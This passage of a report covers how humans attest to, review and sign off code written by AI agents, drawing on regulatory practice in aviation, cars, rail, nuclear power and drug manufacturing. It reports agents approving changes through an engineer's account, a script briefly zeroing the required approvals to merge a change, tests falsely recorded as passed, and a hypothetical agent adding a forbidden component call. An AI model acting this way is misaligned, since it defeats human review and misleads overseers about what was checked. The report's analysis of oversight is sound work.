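The record must show all three whenever it is displayed or printed. Other sections require the signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can easily copy the signature to another record, and allow only the signature's owner to use it. A pump maker whose AI agents signed such records through an engineer's account would seem to break that last requirement.

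Stating what a signature means prevents a colleague from mistaking an author's signature for a reviewer's. However, the word "review" is enough to satisfy section 11.50, and a reader can't tell from it what the reviewer checked.

### What an attestation should state

| Part of the statement | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Version examined | "The latest code" | An identifier that only one version can have |
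| Intent | "The ticket" | "Version 3 of the approved requirements" |
| Checked personally | "Reviewed" | "I read every edit and ran the three pressure tests" |
| Taken from tools or other people | "Tests pass" | "I relied on the build server's report that all the older tests ran and passed" |
| Not checked | Nothing | "I have not tested soft tubing" |
| Decision | "Looks good" | "I accept this version for use with standard tubing only" |

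People most often fail to separate what they checked from what they took from a tool. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and so accepted the code and ran the test cases. An attester could honestly record that, and a colleague could then decide whether it was enough, which they couldn't do if the attester wrote only "reviewed".

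*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), in discussing records of responsibility, raises a similar problem with phrases such as "the agent decided". If an agent chose a five-second timeout, the statement should record that the agent set it and that the signer accepted it, and why.

For the bank's build server, once the agent has corrected the retry logic, a light-review statement could read:

> I asked an agent to make the build server retry failed downloads up to three times. I have checked commit 7c1e… against that request. I read every edit, then tried a dropped connection and a corrupted file. The server stopped after three retries and rejected the corrupted file. I relied on the automated tests for everything else. I have not tried it under heavy load, and no colleague has reviewed it. I approve it for the build server only.
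>
> Dana Reyes, author of the request, 9 October 2026, 14:20 UTC

The heavy-review statement for the corrected pump software has to cover more:

> I am signing as the independent reviewer and did not request or direct any part of this change. I compared commit 91d4… with version 3 of the approved requirements for stopping the pump when a tube is blocked. I worked out the expected results before opening the code, and I matched every edit to a requirement. On a test pump, I ran the three pressure tests and disconnected the sensor, and the pump behaved as required. The low-battery alarm still has high priority. I relied on the build server's report that all 412 tests from the last release ran unedited and passed, and on the clinical specialist's approval of the time limits. I have not tested soft tubing or assessed the hospital rollout. I accept this version for use with standard tubing only.
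>
> Tomas Lind, firmware safety engineer, 9 October 2026, 16:05 UTC

The signer should write the list of personal checks. An agent could draft a convincing one, but it might include checks that nobody made.

### Tying the statement to one version

The commit identifiers in those statements, shortened here, are cryptographic hashes, which are strings that a program calculates from the contents of files. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash, so anyone can recalculate it later to check whether they have the version the attester examined. A branch name such as "main" can't identify that version because it points to a new one after every merge.

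Some older hash functions are no longer safe for this purpose. An attacker can construct a harmless file and a malicious one with the same SHA-1 hash, have a reviewer approve the harmless one, and submit the other. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a set of guidelines on software supply-chain security, recommends a stronger function such as SHA-256. Many Git repositories still use SHA-1, so a pump maker might add a SHA-256 hash of the source files. It should also record a hash of the built program, which is what the hospital will install.

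If an agent edits the code after the signature, the hash no longer matches and the attestation doesn't cover the new version. For two-party review, SLSA's *Source* requires approval of the final version. It also limits an approval to one context, such as one branch of one repository, and code that is right in one context can be wrong in another. The corrected pump code, for example, would wait a twentieth of a second instead of half a second in a pump whose sensor takes 1,000 samples a second.

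Dismissing approvals takes up reviewers' time. From 28 September to 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the code had changed. In 29 cases, the developer or agent had only brought the branch up to date with the main branch, and in 26, there were new edits on top of the approved version. In the other 51, somebody had rewritten the branch's history. One engineer said that re-approving an unchanged set of edits took "close to zero effort". That is fine when the edits are unchanged, but a habit of quick re-approval could let an agent's late edit through.

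An older SLSA page allows teams to accept this risk and keep old approvals. For heavy review, a better choice would be an example control in SLSA's *Source* that shows reviewers exactly how the new version differs from the one they last reviewed.

### Deciding what to review again

Repeating a whole heavy review after every small edit would be wasteful. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, propose splitting the evidence into separate claims, such as "the pressure tests pass", and working out which ones an edit affects. Their tool ties each claim to a hash of the relevant component and everything that component depends on. Suppose the pump's pressure monitor uses the sensor code, which uses the clock code:

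hash(sensor) = H(sensor files, hash(clock))

hash(monitor) = H(monitor files, hash(sensor))

H is the hash function. An edit to the clock changes the sensor's hash and therefore the monitor's, so the claim about the pressure tests expires even though nobody edited the monitor. An edit to the screen doesn't change the monitor's hash.

Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to four randomly chosen components in each of five public codebases. With this method, 8% to 82% of the claims needed rechecking, depending on how interconnected the code was. A single hash for the whole codebase would have required rechecking every claim. Hashing each component alone would have missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking.

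The method works only for dependencies that the tool can find in the code, so it would miss a screen animation that delays the alarm because the two share a processor. Some claims also concern the whole change, such as "Every edit matches a requirement," and these expire after any edit.

| What happens after signing | What the attester does before signing again |
|---|---|
| The developer corrects a comment | Confirms that the built program is identical |
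| The agent edits the pump's screen | Matches the new edits to requirements, checks the alarm's timing and reruns the tests |
| The agent edits the sensor code | Does the same and repeats every pressure check |
| The clinical specialist changes a time limit | Starts again from the new requirements |
| The maker fits a different sensor | Repeats the timing checks, although the code and its hash are unchanged |

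### What provenance records can show

A provenance record can supply much of the factual part of an attestation. in-toto, an open-source project, provides a common format for such records. Each one identifies a piece of software by its hash and contains a signed claim about it, for example that a particular server built it from particular source code. SLSA defines levels of assurance that rely on such records. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added levels for how people write and review source code. At level 2, the record shows who changed a branch, when, and which controls applied. Level 4 requires agreement from two "trusted persons", whom SLSA defines as humans.

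The records contain very little about the review itself. A guest post by in-toto's maintainers on SLSA's site (SLSA, 2023) gives an example of a human-review record. Apart from identifying the code, it holds the result "PASSED", a link and a time. According to autogov's tool documentation, *predicate* (2026), neither SLSA nor in-toto has a standard record type for source review, so toolmakers define their own. A company could put a full attestation in such a record, and the signature would then protect the wording from later edits but would not guarantee that it was true.

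The record also cannot show who made a decision if people and agents share an account. From 28 September onwards, the account of Bashi AI's lead, Manji, was used to approve colleagues' changes 88 times, and saved transcripts showed that agents had submitted every approval. Neither GitHub nor the transcripts showed whether Manji had decided to accept the changes. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people. An agent's note that its user had approved a change would not be independent evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not the user had approved.

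A company should keep the original logs of the agent's sessions as well as any AI-written summaries of them. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that such summaries left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

Even so, provenance can improve a review if reviewers see it in time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When told which code was machine-generated, they checked more and repaired it better, though the work was also more demanding.

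### Refusing to sign, or signing for part

A refusal should name the version, the requirement that failed, the evidence, and what would persuade the reviewer to sign. It should stay in the change's record after the developer fixes the fault. Otherwise, a developer could ask one colleague after another until somebody signed, and the record would show only the last answer. Tiwari and colleagues' tool keeps failed checks permanently, and after three rounds of objections only a person can settle the dispute.

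Each attester can also sign for only the part they are competent to judge, as the firmware engineer and the clinical specialist would for the pump. Someone must then confirm that the signatures together cover every claim the release needs.

Most approval buttons don't let a reviewer give a partial answer. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", that somebody correct a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as full approvals, and both changes merged without the correction. Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes, which blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

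### How long to keep the record, and what an auditor looks for

Part 11 requires companies to keep the log of who created, altered or deleted a record for at least as long as the record itself. Other rules set that period. For a pump, a sensible minimum would be as long as any hospital uses that software version, plus the time in which an injured patient could bring a claim.

The default settings of coding tools may fall far short of this. Claude Code, the agent Bashi AI used, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could study sessions only from mid-September, although the project had started in July. The company must also keep the code, requirements and test results, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash.

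Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to examine changes that reached customers. Of the 71 changes that relied on an approval submitted by an agent, 43 reached customers. For each change, an auditor can check whether someone other than the author approved the exact version that merged, and did so before the merge. The tests should also have passed on that version before the merge.

Working this out from the platform's original records is safer than accepting a company's summary. At Bashi AI, a script once set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Another script recorded four changes as having passed tests that they had not passed. Both happened just before the period in which all 263 changes complied, so an auditor should also ask when the controls were off.

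The 71 changes would have passed all of these checks. To learn whether a person made the decision, the auditor has to interview the signer about what they examined and compare the answer with the attestation.

### Who is liable when an attested change fails

The employer's liability is a separate question from the signer's. In many countries, an employer is generally liable for harm its employees negligently cause in their work. A patient or customer would therefore usually claim against the company, and might also have a claim over a defective product or a broken contract. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), a software paper rather than a legal authority, describes the law as treating AI systems as tools and placing responsibility on those who build, deploy or adjust them. Under that approach, a company can't easily blame the agent, but how responsibility is divided between the company and the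 agent's supplier remains unsettled.

Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM doesn't settle that division and cites no case that does. It notes that software vendors still use the disclaimers they wrote when people read the code. These disclaimers may limit what a customer can recover from the vendor, but they don't determine whether the person who signed is also liable.

The signer can lose their job regardless of the law. Their legal liability depends on the country, their contract, any professional licence, and what they knew when they signed. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't imprison a language model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which individual developers may take the blame. But that scandal involved deliberate cheating, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to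 an engineer who checked carefully and missed a fault. Someone who signs for a test they never ran is in a much weaker position than that engineer.

Part 11 makes an electronic signature as binding as a handwritten one. To deter falsification, it also requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures. It does not specify who pays if a patient is hurt.

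Liability is harder to assign when the signer relied on a tool. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives the example of a developer who approves a change because an AI system produced a confident but misleading security report. A precise attestation would show that the developer relied on the report and never claimed to have checked the code's security personally. It could also count against the developer by proving they knew that no person had checked it. Attesters should therefore ask their employer in writing, before signing anything, whether it will defend them and cover claims against them personally.

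## Practice in aviation, cars, rail and nuclear power

In these four industries, the reviewer's attestation is the first of several signatures. A second person relies on it when signing for the finished product, and a third person or an authority checks the second person's claim.

| Industry | Who signs for the result | What they sign | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | The aircraft maker | A statement that the design complies with the airworthiness rules | The aviation regulator, partly through engineers it has authorised |
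| Cars (ISO 26262) | The person responsible for the release | The release for production, which names the version and the supporting documents | An independent safety assessor |
| Rail (EU) | The validator, then the company introducing the system | Agreement to release the software, then a declaration that the hazards are under control | An independent assessor |
| Nuclear power (US) | An officer of the plant's operator | A licence application, under oath | An independent verification team, then the nuclear regulator |

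Most of the rules behind these signatures are older than coding agents. They demand evidence about the software, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### Aviation: from a review record to a finding of compliance

Suppose an agent edits the software that warns pilots when cabin pressure falls. A reviewer completes a checklist based on the DO-178C objectives, and the record then passes through several hands:

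1. The aircraft maker's quality staff confirm that the records are complete and that they can rebuild the released program from its stored source code.
2. The maker writes a summary that compares what the team did with the plan it agreed with the regulator, and lists any known faults.
3. A designated engineering representative examines the evidence and signs a form that approves it or recommends approval.
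4. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies the aircraft design once it has a finding of compliance for every rule that applies.

The FAA authorises private engineers, called designated engineering representatives (DERs), to make some findings on its behalf. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) sets out their procedures and the limits of their authority. Large manufacturers can hold a similar authorisation, and their own staff then make the findings.

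Many DERs work for the company whose designs they judge, so the arrangement depends on their willingness to reject its designs. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised how much certification work the FAA had delegated to Boeing.

A DER also sees a change late and mostly through its records. If the checklist for the cabin-pressure change contains only the word "reviewed", the DER has to trust it or reopen the code. A precise attestation gives the DER a specific claim to test.

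This stage can continue long after the aircraft has flown. Boeing completed the last planned certification flight of its 737 MAX 10 in July 2026, after 976 flights, but still had to give the FAA safety assessments and other documents, according to AVweb's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*. A software fault then delayed certification because it could make an automated navigation function unavailable after a pilot abandoned a landing. An FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern, and Boeing is preparing a permanent fix. The article does not connect the fault with AI.

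The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's design organisation. Compliance verification engineers inside that organisation sign that the evidence shows compliance. They too are usually employees, but they must be independent of the people who produced the evidence.

### Qualify the agent, or verify everything it produces

An aircraft maker that uses a coding agent can either verify everything the agent produces or show that the agent is reliable enough to make some of that verification unnecessary. The second option is called tool qualification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* explains that a company that relies on a tool's output without full manual verification must qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C.

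DO-330 sets five levels of tool qualification. For the most critical aircraft software, a tool that writes code needs the strictest level because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft. A tool that only checks code can miss a mistake but can't add one, so it needs one of the two lightest levels.

At the strictest level, the company needs detailed requirements for the tool and evidence from the tool's own development that it meets them. Engineers can do this for a program that turns design diagrams into code, because each symbol has a defined translation. For a coding agent, they would have to define the right code for any request written in prose. They would also have to trace a large language model's behaviour back to requirements, although the model learned it from data and nobody designed it line by line.

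Charrier (2026) gives other reasons in *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk at a workshop on using Linux in safety-critical devices. He works for Wind River, which makes software for such devices. He notes that a model's results are probabilistic, whereas qualification expects a tool to be predictable. He also asks how the model was trained and whether anyone can estimate its error rate or explain its decisions. He concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

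Unpredictability is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. A company could freeze one version of a model and fix its settings so that the same request nearly always produced the same code. Repeatable output is useful for an investigation, but it can still be wrong. If the agent had confused milliseconds with samples, it would keep making the same mistake.

Aviation companies often verify all of a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. They seldom qualify their compilers, for example. Under DO-178C, they can accept a compiler for a particular program once they have successfully verified the program it produced. They can treat a coding agent the same way, but the verification must also catch any requests the agent misread.

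EASA endorsed this division for AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, writing that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). A company that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach and is not binding.

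The words "fully" and "independently" both matter here. A team that reads only a sample of the agent's edits has not fully verified them. If people skip their own review because a second agent has reviewed the code, they are relying on that agent, which then needs qualification itself. Adding agents therefore doesn't remove the need for human review.

A conventional checker can remove some of the manual checking. If the company qualifies a program that detects breaches of its coding rules, it can run that program on the agent's code and stop checking those rules by hand. Qualifying such a program is realistic because it has a narrow job with known right answers. People still have to check whether the cabin-pressure warning comes on at the right pressure.

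### Where the aviation regulators stand

The FAA does not seem to have published a rule specific to AI-written aircraft code. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mainly concerns AI that operates on board an aircraft. The roadmap says AI is a tool and "is not accountable for anything", so the designer has to answer for the system. This principle would also apply to a coding agent. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this makes it unclear who is responsible.

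The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* makes the agency's staff responsible for checking AI-produced content for validity, accuracy and completeness before they publish it. The rule doesn't apply to aircraft makers, but like the roadmap, it puts the duty on the person who uses the output.

EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Both proposals deal with AI systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as software that helps a crew compare options. An agent that writes conventional code on the ground is a different case. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "trustworthy AI tools" as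 a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

New standards may eventually make qualification easier. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026, but it mainly addresses AI inside aircraft systems. Until a regulator accepts a practical way to qualify a coding agent, a manufacturer should budget for verifying all of the agent's output.

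### Cars: confirmation reviews and the safety assessment

ISO 26262 puts three kinds of check between a carmaker's daily work and the release. It calls them confirmation measures.

| Check | What the checker examines | What it could find after an agent changed the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | Whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or safety plan, is sound and complete | The hazard analysis does not cover a new braking mode |
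| Functional safety audit | Whether the team followed the process it committed to | The team merged agent-written changes without the planned review |
| Functional safety assessment | Whether the vehicle function achieves safety as a whole | The evidence does not support the claim that the brakes are safe |

The assessor recommends accepting the function, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it. The person responsible for the release then signs a document that gives the version, the configuration, the date and the supporting evidence.

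ISO 26262 is not a law. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the software beforehand. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, but the carmaker, its suppliers and the assessors they hire still do much of the detailed software checking.

None of the three checks involves reading every edit, so an agent can make a signed safety document untrue without anyone noticing. Qt's *AI is an Amplifier. But What is it Amplifying?* gives a hypothetical example. A car's design forbids a component of low criticality from calling a highly critical one, so that a fault in the first cannot disturb the second. An agent connects the two to make a feature work, and a tired reviewer misses the change. Qt sells tools that check for such connections, but the mechanism is plausible. The safety case, which is the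 documented argument that the car is safe, would still describe the components as separate.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how a proposed change affects safety before somebody authorises it. But when an agent adds a connection nobody requested, there is no change request, so nobody analyses the connection unless a reviewer matches every edit to a requirement. A tool that blocks forbidden calls would be a more dependable safeguard against this fault.

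The standard also has its own version of the choice between qualifying a tool and checking its output. The team first asks whether an error in the tool could introduce or hide a safety fault, as an error in a coding agent that writes safety-related code could. It then estimates how likely its other work is to prevent or detect such an error. If the team is highly confident of detection, the tool needs no qualification.

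A carmaker that claims high confidence because a person reviews all output should have evidence of how many faults its reviewers catch, for example from a test with planted defects.

### How MISRA's rules classify AI-written code

Many carmakers require their C code to follow MISRA C, a set of rules that excludes error-prone features of the language. MISRA, a collaboration between manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, has for years let teams relax some of these rules for automatically generated code. This raises the question of whether an AI agent's code qualifies.

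MISRA (2025) describes automatic code generation as translating a model, a diagram that engineers can run as a simulation, into source code, and compares this with what a compiler does. Code written by an AI agent usually falls outside this definition, because an agent that works from a request in prose is not translating a model.

According to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, an announcement from a company that sells code checkers, teams following MISRA C:2025 should treat AI-generated code like handwritten code. The standard therefore advises against using the relaxed rules for it.

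MISRA C relaxes some rules for generated code, which Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce, quoted in eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, describes as code that no human ever reads or modifies. A rule against names that differ only by a lowercase "l" and a "1" is pointless if nobody reads the code. Reviewers do have to read an agent's code, so a confusing name could hide a fault from them.

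A model also gives engineers something to compare the code with. MISRA explains that ISO 26262 calls for back-to-back testing, which means running the same test cases on the model and the generated code and checking that the results are comparable. A request in prose can't produce results to compare. But a carmaker that already has an approved model of its brake controller can test an agent's code against that model, so the expected results don't come from the agent.

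Models need help following MISRA's coding rules. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, a preprint that tested four models on 26 C++ programming tasks, reports the reduction stated in its title. But MISRA warns that compliance alone does not ensure error-free software. For example, a brake controller can comply with every coding rule and still release the brakes at the wrong speed.

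### What developers at AUMOVIO did with a verification tool

AUMOVIO, a German maker of car electronics, has tried an assistant that treats checking and writing as separate jobs. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe the system and a two-week pilot in *Generation and Verification*. Most of them work for Amazon Web Services, which supplies the platform the system runs on, and the rest work for AUMOVIO.

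The assistant gives developers three tools: *generate* writes a function, *edit* alters one, and *verify* checks code against rules inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard. Most coding agents decide when to check their own work, but here the developer can also run *verify* directly on any code. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether that code needs scrutiny.

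In the first test, the models wrote, without developers, 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production. An automated checker counted how often each version broke a rule.

| Rules | Breaches per function, engineers' code | Breaches per function, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules, C | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Architecture rules, C | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| Coding rules, C++ | 0.84 | 1.25 |
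| Architecture rules, C++ | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models beat the engineers on C, although the models scored much better. The checker looks for patterns in the text of one function at a time. One rule requires a function to confirm that data exists before using it. An engineer may omit this check because another part of the program has already made it, but the checker still counts a breach. A model inserts the check everywhere and scores well, even though the extra steps use memory and can complicate a controller's timing.

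The test also did not show whether the code worked, because nobody compiled the functions, ran tests on them or checked that they met their requirements. A function could have scored perfectly and still done the wrong thing, so an attester should not treat a low count of breaches as evidence that the code behaves correctly.

Nine developers then used the assistant on their own production work and answered a survey. *Verify* ranked as the most-used tool with four selections, against three each for *generate* and *edit*, and some developers picked more than one tool. A single different answer could have produced a tie, so the ranking is weak evidence of what other developers would do.

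Developers also ran *verify* on code that people had already written. Carmakers have large amounts of older code, and a checker that works on all of it can be useful even to a team that never lets an agent write code.

The developers did not fully trust the assistant's code. Of the nine, one said it always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. Their caution seems justified, given what the scores left out. Six of the eight who answered another question preferred the configuration that tended to respond faster, which suggests that developers may not use a slow check.

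All of this comes from volunteers at one company, and the researchers did not record how often anyone used each tool or whether any generated code reached a vehicle. They state that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces.

Giving developers control of the check also provides less independence than ISO 26262 specifies, because the developer who prompted the agent may run *verify* and interpret the result. The models also received the same rules that the checker applied, so anything important that the rules omit can be missing from both the code and the check.

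### Rail: a validator who can refuse the release

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, divides the checking among people with different jobs. Suppose an agent edits the software that stops two trains from entering the same section of track. The developer who directed the agent is the implementer, and a tester runs the tests. A verifier checks that each stage of the work follows from the one before, for example that the code matches the design. A validator decides whether the finished software suits its intended use and whether to agree to its release. An assessor, usually from outside the supplier, then judges whether the software and the process behind it meet the standard.

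At the highest integrity levels, the verifier can't also be the implementer, the tester or the validator. The project manager, who has a deadline to meet, has no authority over the validator's decision. In many software companies, by contrast, the reviewer reports to the manager who wants the software released.

Under EU law, a company that introduces a significant change to the railway must sign a written declaration that it has identified the hazards and controls their risks to an acceptable level. The company signs after an independent body has reported on the safety assessment.

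These roles require people with documented competence, so an agent cannot fill any of them. A verifier could, however, use an agent to draft the verification report. If that agent also wrote the code, or runs on the same model as the agent that did, much of the thinking would come from one source even though the organisation chart lists two people. The validator should therefore ask which tools each person used.

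### Nuclear power: independent verification and shared faults

In a nuclear plant, the strictest rules apply to safety systems, such as the one that shuts down the reactor when temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. US regulations require someone other than the original designers to check the design, but the checkers may work for the same organisation. For safety software, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance builds on IEEE 1012, the standard for independent verification.

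The verification team reports what it checked and any faults that remain. If installing the system requires a change to the plant's licence, an officer of the operating company signs the application under oath, and the commission's staff do their own safety evaluation. If an engineer carelessly marks code as reviewed, that record could therefore end up supporting a sworn statement by someone who has never seen the code.

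Nuclear engineers also worry about *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Four copies of a shutdown system protect against a broken sensor, but if all four run the same faulty program, they can fail together. Plants may therefore need a backup that works differently, sometimes designed by a separate team.

Coding agents could weaken that protection. Suppose the main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 emergencies. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million:

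0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose both teams used the same model, and one in ten of the main system's failures comes from a misreading that the backup shares. Those failures alone would disable both systems once in 10,000 emergencies:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The risk is about a hundred times higher, even though each system looks as reliable as before. The numbers are invented, and human teams also share misconceptions. But two teams that use the same model have another way to make the same mistake, and a reviewer who examines only one system cannot see it.

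### What the existing rules already cover

All four industries let a team use a tool that it can't fully trust, provided something else catches the tool's errors.

| Standard | Show that the tool is trustworthy | Or catch its errors |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aviation) | Qualify the tool under DO-330 | Fully verify its output |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Qualify the tool to the level the risk demands | Show high confidence that other work will prevent or detect its errors |
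| EN 50716 (rail) | Show that the tool's output conforms to its specification | Show that the team will detect failures in the output |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 (nuclear) | Validate the tool | Use it so that later verification finds the defects |

For a coding agent, the last column is the realistic one, and it already applies without any new rule on AI. The duties to trace code to requirements, control changes, have separate people check critical work, and put a person's name on the release also apply already. A company does not need to wait for its regulator to mention coding agents.

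The industries differ most in who can stop a release. A regulator can block an unsafe aircraft or reactor design. In rail, a validator within the supplier can refuse the release. In a car company, stopping a release depends largely on whether managers act on an assessor's rejection, particularly in countries where no authority approves the car before sale. Companies outside these industries could copy the railway arrangement most easily, since it needs only a reporting line that bypasses the project manager.

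Existing rules on independence separate people, teams and budgets, but they were not designed for separate people who use the same model. An organisation can partly address this by recording which model was used for the requirements, the code, the tests and the review. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging the prompts and the model's identity.

The amount of code is a harder problem. The standards require the same verification however fast the code is written, so the number of changes a company in these industries can release depends on how many its people can verify.

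## Practice in medicine and finance

In April 2026 the FDA cited a drug company for relying on documents that AI agents had written and nobody had properly checked. Although the case did not involve agent-written software, the agency's reasoning is the clearest statement so far of what a medicines regulator expects from the person who approves agents' work. No equally direct ruling on agent-written code seems to exist for medical devices or banking, so device makers and banks have to work from older rules on who may approve a change.

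### A drug maker that relied on its AI agent

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected it for three days in October 2025. The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), lists insects and filth in the building, drugs released without tests for harmful microbes, and a quality unit that had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release.

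Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. It had done this to comply with FDA rules. But it had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing beforehand that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification describes. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

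The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires a drug company's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The agency wrote that a company may use AI to help draft such documents but must then review them for accuracy and compliance, which Purolea had not done. The missing process validation violated a different section, 211.100.

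Purolea had already stopped production. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA also advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thinks the problem was that nobody reviewed the AI drafts and nobody at the company knew enough to see that they were wrong. She does not think the FDA objects to drafting with AI. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, agrees that the agency applied an existing standard. He also blames automation bias, because people check polished documents less carefully. Automation bias may well matter elsewhere, but the FDA describes documents that nobody reviewed, so it isn't needed to explain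 this case.

The missing process validation has the most direct lesson for software. A reviewer could have found every line of Purolea's procedures correct and still not noticed that a whole activity was absent. A reviewer could likewise miss that an agent-written specification for an infusion pump omits what should happen if the pressure sensor fails. To find such omissions, a reviewer needs a list of what should be covered that did not come from the agent. For a drug company that list is the regulations, and for an infusion pump it includes the hazard study.

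Authorisation alone would not protect anyone. If Purolea's owner had formally cleared the documents, the record would have looked better without the drugs being any safer. Other parts of the drug rules require staff to have the education, training or experience for their jobs, so whoever clears an agent's work has to be competent as well as authorised.

The warning letter's lessons carry over to software only in part. The letter sets out the FDA's view of one company and is not a court ruling. It also concerns drugs, and device software falls under different rules. Software has one advantage over a written procedure, because people can run it and see what it does before it reaches a patient.

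### The EU's rules on computerised systems and AI

Annex 11 of the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice covers drug makers' computerised systems. Under the version in force, which dates from 2011, companies should change these systems only through a defined procedure, use suitably qualified staff, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the software's developers worked under an appropriate quality system. These expectations are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

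The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted in 2025 on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. Neither seems to be final. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency had earlier expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

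Annex 11 may take longer. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, an undated news item, reports that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments on it but still had to review them in detail. Makers of veterinary medicines already have directly binding EU rules, which took effect on 16 July 2026 and include an annex on computerised systems and data integrity, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

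PIC/S's draft on AI, *Annex 22*, covers models used in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models do not meet these conditions, so under the draft companies should not use them in critical applications. In other applications, qualified and trained staff must take responsibility for whether the output is suitable.

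The draft does not mention writing software, so it is unclear how this would affect a coding agent. Suppose an agent writes an ordinary program that controls a tablet press. The finished program does not contain the language model and always gives the same output for the same input. The natural reading is that Annex 11, not Annex 22, would govern the program. Purolea's documents are a harder case. A drug specification directly affects product quality, so a strict reader might conclude that the European draft bars a language model from writing one, even with a human review that would satisfy the FDA.

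The ban may not last. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its possible effect on the product and the patient instead of by its type (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). For a workshop in June and July 2026, the agency asked experts what human oversight a company would still need if it put technical safeguards around a language model, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*).

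The draft's approach to reviewers is useful whether or not the ban is kept. A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records. For the riskiest work, the person may have to check every output. A pump maker could apply the same rule to coding agents.

In the Pharmaceutical Online article, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a fault that careful reviewers missed. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and every one looked reasonable. Months later, a comparison across sites showed that one site's incidents had never received a high rating, although some should have. The model was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When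 the model did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium.

No reviewer could have seen that pattern in a single incident. Bhandari does not name the client or give numbers, but the mechanism is believable. A bank could have the same problem if an agent always described changes to one old system as minor. Each description might look plausible to the person approving it, so somebody also needs to look at several months of approvals together.

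### Medical devices: three safety classes

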